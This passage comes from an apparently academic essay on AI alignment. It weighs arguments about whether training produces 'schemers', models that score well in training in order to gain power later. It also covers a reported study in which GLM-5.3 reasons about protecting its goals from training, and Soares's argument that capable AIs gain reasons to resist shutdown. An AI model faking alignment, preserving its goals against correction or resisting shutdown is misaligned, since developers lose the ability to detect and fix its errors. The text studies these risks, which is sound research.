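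A model that protects its goals would be closer to a self-correcting system, and there is now an early sign of one. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect its later training. For example, it considers that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and weighs this when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training. Their best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning.

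In these examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a misaligned model could behave well during training to avoid being changed. Such a model would also have a basin of attraction, but around the wrong goals. Christiano's argument requires an AI that wants its developers to find and correct its errors, whereas this reasoning can protect whatever goals the model already believes it should pursue. If that belief is wrong, good behaviour during training hides the error from the developers. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, since testing only the finished model may be too late.

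## Alignment arguments from nearness, volume and getting stuck

A model can behave well throughout training and still have a bad goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the most worrying case, a "schemer" that scores well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer and a well-meaning model can earn the same reward, so we can't tell from reward alone which of them training will produce. People often argue from the shape of parameter space instead, considering which goals are nearby, which take up the most room and which are hard for training to leave.

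### The nearest goal that scores well

Carlsmith's nearness argument starts with a half-trained model that has just learned enough about the world to know that it is in training, but whose goal doesn't yet earn full reward. For example, its developers might want it to collect gold coins within an episode (the stretch of time over which training rewards it), while its actual goal is to collect round gold things in that episode. In this argument, further training will then turn the goal into the nearest one that does earn full reward. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would earn it, because the model would have a reason to score well now in order to pursue the goal later. Since there are so many such goals, one is probably close to the model's current goal. Dropping the time limit from "collect round gold things in this episode" might be enough to produce one.

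Carlsmith points out that the intended goal is probably close too, because training has been pushing the model towards it. He compares the two kinds of goal to restaurants. If ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones are scattered at random near someone's house, there is a 91% chance that the nearest is Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are on one street, they count as a single location, and the chance falls to about 1 in 11. Schemers' goals may be clustered in this way, because a model that cares only about the current episode would need a longer time horizon to have any of them. If training can't easily lengthen the horizon, all of these goals are far away.

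It is also unclear what "near" measures. Networks don't store their goals as English sentences, so deleting a time limit may not be a small change to the network, even though it is a small change to the sentence. Behaviour in training can't be used to tell which goal is nearer, because a perfect schemer and a perfectly well-meaning model act alike there and so are equally far from the current model. Nobody has measured the distance in weights. Carlsmith uses "nearest" for whichever change training will make, which is roughly the direction in which reward rises fastest. Training then moves to the nearest goal by definition, and we need a separate reason to think that the steepest direction leads to scheming.

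We can't infer how steeply reward rises in the direction of a goal from the goal's description or its current influence on behaviour. Suppose a good motive has strength u₁u₂, a scheming motive has strength v₁v₂, and the reward depends only on their sum. If the u weights are 1 and 0.1 and the v weights are 0.2 and 0.5, both motives have strength 0.1. But each grows at a rate proportional to the sum of its squared weights, which is 1.01 for the good motive and 0.29 for the scheming one. Training therefore strengthens the good motive about 3.5 times as fast at first. If the weights were swapped, training would strengthen the scheming motive faster instead.

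Training also moves in small steps, each of which has to raise the reward. If only a model that cares about next year benefits from scheming, a model that starts to care about next week gains nothing, and may lose reward by saving resources for later. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, but can't rule out that a space with so many dimensions contains a smooth route. Even if such a route exists, training may be too slow to follow it, as it is for Furman and colleagues' networks on some tasks.

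Without the picture, the argument still gives a reason to look for schemers, because many long-term goals would produce good behaviour in training, and training could strengthen one that had begun to form. It doesn't show that scheming is more likely than the alternatives. In the o3 training run described earlier, the model focused more and more on what its grader would reward, which is consistent with both a schemer and a model whose goal is simply reward.

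### Counting schemers

A second argument, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, is based on how many possible models could earn full reward, regardless of the path training takes to reach them. A well-meaning model needs a fairly specific goal to earn full reward, while a schemer could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips or staples. Since there are more possible schemers, the argument goes, training will probably produce one.

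Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ different functions fit all the examples. Only about 1 in 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these functions correctly adds even half of the remaining pairs. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost certainly fail on new pairs. But real networks do generalise, and wider ones, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better.

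Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely, because the answer then depends on how we divide the possibilities. Schemers make up nearly all of the possibilities if we count individual goals, but a third if we count three types of model (schemers, reward-seekers and well-meaning models).

This is a good reply to the strict argument, but Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would have led us to expect overfitting. That is true, and overfitting would have been a reasonable worry before anyone had trained such networks. Experiments settled the question because an overfitted network fails on new examples. A schemer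 may pass the same tests, so the success of deep learning is weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

A better calculation multiplies the number of schemers by the share of parameter space that each one fills. Suppose there are a million scheming goals for every harmless one, but scheming needs extra reasoning that restricts some additional weights to a tenth of their range. If three weights are restricted, each schemer fills a thousandth as much space as a harmless model, so schemers together fill a thousand times as much space as harmless models. With ten restricted weights, schemers together fill a ten-thousandth as much space as harmless models.

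Nobody knows the real figure. A schemer with a simpler goal might need fewer weights, but Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-weight model. Any large model will also need such concepts to understand the world. Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning that scheming requires to matter more than the saving in weights, though perhaps not by much.

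### How much room a trained network takes up

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure such volumes. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in a straight line until the network's behaviour had changed by a KL divergence of 0.01. They repeated this in many directions and weighted each point by how likely random initialization was to produce it. This gave an estimate of the chance that randomly drawn weights would produce a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is equivalent to about 12 decimal digits per weight.

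Volumes estimated from random directions are far too small, as an earlier section explained. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by testing the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. They poisoned an image classifier, as Huang and colleagues did, and it ended training with a smaller volume than an ordinary one, even though they measured both without the images used for the poisoning. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume.

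A network with a large volume can still do badly on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of the MNIST digits. They compared the networks' volumes using only the loss on the smallest set, which all the networks fitted. The networks trained on that set alone had the largest volumes but did worst on new digits. So where volume predicts what training will find, it can predict a bad result. If the training examples don't separate schemers from well-meaning models, the schemers could have the larger volume.

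The volume argument also assumes that training resembles a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Drawing networks at random until one fitted the data would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many networks reach each accuracy. Nearly all the networks that fitted the training images had about the same accuracy on new images. The table compares this typical accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent, for a network with 75,958 weights.

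| Training images | MNIST, random draw | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random draw | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Volume matters, since a random network that fits 600 digits gets 75% of new ones right, while guessing would get 10%. But gradient descent did better in every case. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage, which they measure in percentage points, generally shrinks as the training set grows. Relative to gradient descent, however, the random network did worse on MNIST as the training set grew, making 1.7 times as many errors with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

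Volume is a rough guide to what training finds in small networks, but nobody has measured the volume that schemers occupy. Without that measurement or a specific reason to expect a bias, we can infer almost nothing from the number of possible schemers about how likely training is to produce one. The hazy argument still justifies some concern, but we can't derive a probability from it.

### The same geometry as a reason for optimism

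Some optimists also argue from the volume of weight space that a function fills. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary, so it fills a large region, and training tends to find it. This helps to explain why networks generalise, and Belrose and Pope write that deep learning favours networks that generalise the way people want.

But the simplest function may not be the one people want. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes networks trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are then swapped, the networks always go by colour. Someone who wanted them to go by shape would get a colour classifier every time because of the bias towards simple functions.

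Another optimistic argument relies on the number of dimensions along which minds can vary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity, compares the space of possible minds to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replies that the minds we could build in the near future lie on a low-dimensional surface within that space, so they will differ much less than the sphere suggests. Pope's evidence includes an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers.

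A low-dimensional set can still contain very different models. In the earlier fine-tuning example, moving a model along a single direction was enough to make it usually comply with a harmful request. Pope's other reason for optimism is that near-future AIs will learn mostly from human text, by similar methods, which should make them more like people and like one another. That is plausible, but Juneja and colleagues' copies of BERT had even more in common, and some still learned a different strategy from the rest.

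### A bad goal that stays put

Carlsmith thinks a schemer is most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable goal early and then gets stuck at a local maximum of reward. But a goal can persist even if training isn't stuck. If a bad goal and a good one lead to the same reward, there is no difference in reward to make training replace one with the other.

In the two-weight network, the loss keeps the weights on the valley floor but not at any particular point on it. Noise can move them along the floor, and weight decay pulls them from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) even though the loss is the same at both. Similarly, reward can ensure that a model keeps having a goal that makes it score well without determining which goal it has.

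A schemer's goal is less secure than the image of a trap suggests. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another AI researcher, with the objection that once a model scores well for the sake of later power, its exact goal no longer affects its behaviour in training. The goal could then "float around" among other goals that motivate the same behaviour. Carlsmith imagines someone stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. That person might well end up caring about bricks, or about a different charity. This should not reassure developers much, because the model may still be scheming after its goal changes.

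If a model is stuck in a local minimum, larger steps or more noise can move it out. If its goal earns the same reward as the intended one, developers need situations in which the two goals earn different rewards. For example, a model that wants round gold things rather than coins will lose reward once some of the round gold things are not coins. But this may not work on a schemer that knows it is in training, because it will collect the coins regardless of its goal.

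A real trap matters if the bad goal scores slightly lower than the best one. Some researchers have suggested that a model could even keep itself in a trap during training, though Carlsmith thinks this would be very difficult. Having many dimensions doesn't by itself rule out traps, though one could object that it makes local minima hard to create. Arjevani and colleagues found poor minima in networks of any width, although ordinary starting weights rarely lead to them.

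The claim that a bad goal can persist is therefore stronger without the picture, because equal reward is enough for the goal to persist. The picture wrongly implies that something holds the goal firmly in place.

### Do all runs end alike?

If the result of training depends on the route it takes, two runs of the same process may produce models with different goals. Hubinger calls this high path dependence. With low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution.

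Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence and leans slightly towards low. Copies of BERT can generalise very differently after the same fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning can succeed or fail with an identical setup, which both suggest high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence includes networks that grok arithmetic, which eventually arrive at an exact solution. Chris Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent produces particular functions about as often as randomly drawn starting weights do, counting only the draws that fit the data. Hubinger pictures low path dependence as a space with so many dimensions that training can reach every lowest-loss solution and settle on the simplest.

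The answer depends partly on what one compares. Runs of the two-weight network usually end with different weights that compute the same function, while the copies of BERT differed mainly on trick sentences. For a possible schemer, what matters is how runs differ in situations that training never covered.

Carlsmith adds that the route could matter even if all runs ended alike, because every run might have to learn the same things in the same order. A process that could jump straight to any network might produce a different one. Evolution also searches a space with very many dimensions, yet it seems to have had great difficulty producing wheels. The gap that Pakman and colleagues found between gradient descent and random draws also suggests that the training method matters, at least in small networks.

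We can't tell from the number of dimensions whether separate training runs will end in similar models, but repeating the training can help. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a schemer. Ten runs would then produce a mixture of schemers and other models about 65% of the time, and comparing their internal workings might reveal the difference. If all runs end alike, ten matching models are no more reassuring than one. Scheming could be a concern in either case, and Hubinger considers each separately.

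### A well for capabilities but not for goals

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point become much more capable outside the situations they trained on, and that their good behaviour will not carry over. Soares argues that capabilities form an "attractor well". An AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, and these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and coins. Soares considers what the AI uses its abilities for a "free parameter", with no equally strong well pulling it towards what people want.

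This is a basin of attraction, not a loss basin. In a simple model of the claim, let e be the error in an AI's beliefs and g the distance between its goal and the intended one. If each round of learning halves e and leaves g unchanged, the AI's beliefs become accurate whatever its goal is. But a good goal would then persist just as a bad one would, so the fact that learning doesn't correct g doesn't by itself explain why good behaviour would break down.

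Soares has another reason for expecting that, which is about incentives and does not depend on an attractor. An AI pursuing almost any goal can achieve more if nobody switches it off, so a more capable AI will find more reasons to resist being switched off. Training that taught a weaker AI to accept this may stop working as the AI becomes more capable. The strength of this argument depends on what the AI wants, and Christiano's proposal for corrigibility, discussed in the previous section, is an attempt to create a goal that gives the AI no incentive to resist.

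Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once people were clever enough to understand this, they invented contraceptives rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. Pope objects that evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, and that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal. By contrast, gradient descent changes the whole network, and an AI will probably have a concept of human values during training. These differences weaken the analogy, but an AI can have a concept of what people want without wanting it too.

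Training also influences a model's goals, so g is not entirely free. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training in good behaviour carried over to quite different situations. Soares wouldn't find this very reassuring, because the prediction is about far more capable AI, and Soares expects earlier systems to do well on many tests of alignment. Stated without the attractor, the claim is that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals, and that greater ability gives an AI more reasons to resist control. Both parts could be true, but we need experiments on trained models to learn how strongly training influences goals and whether that influence lasts as abilities grow.
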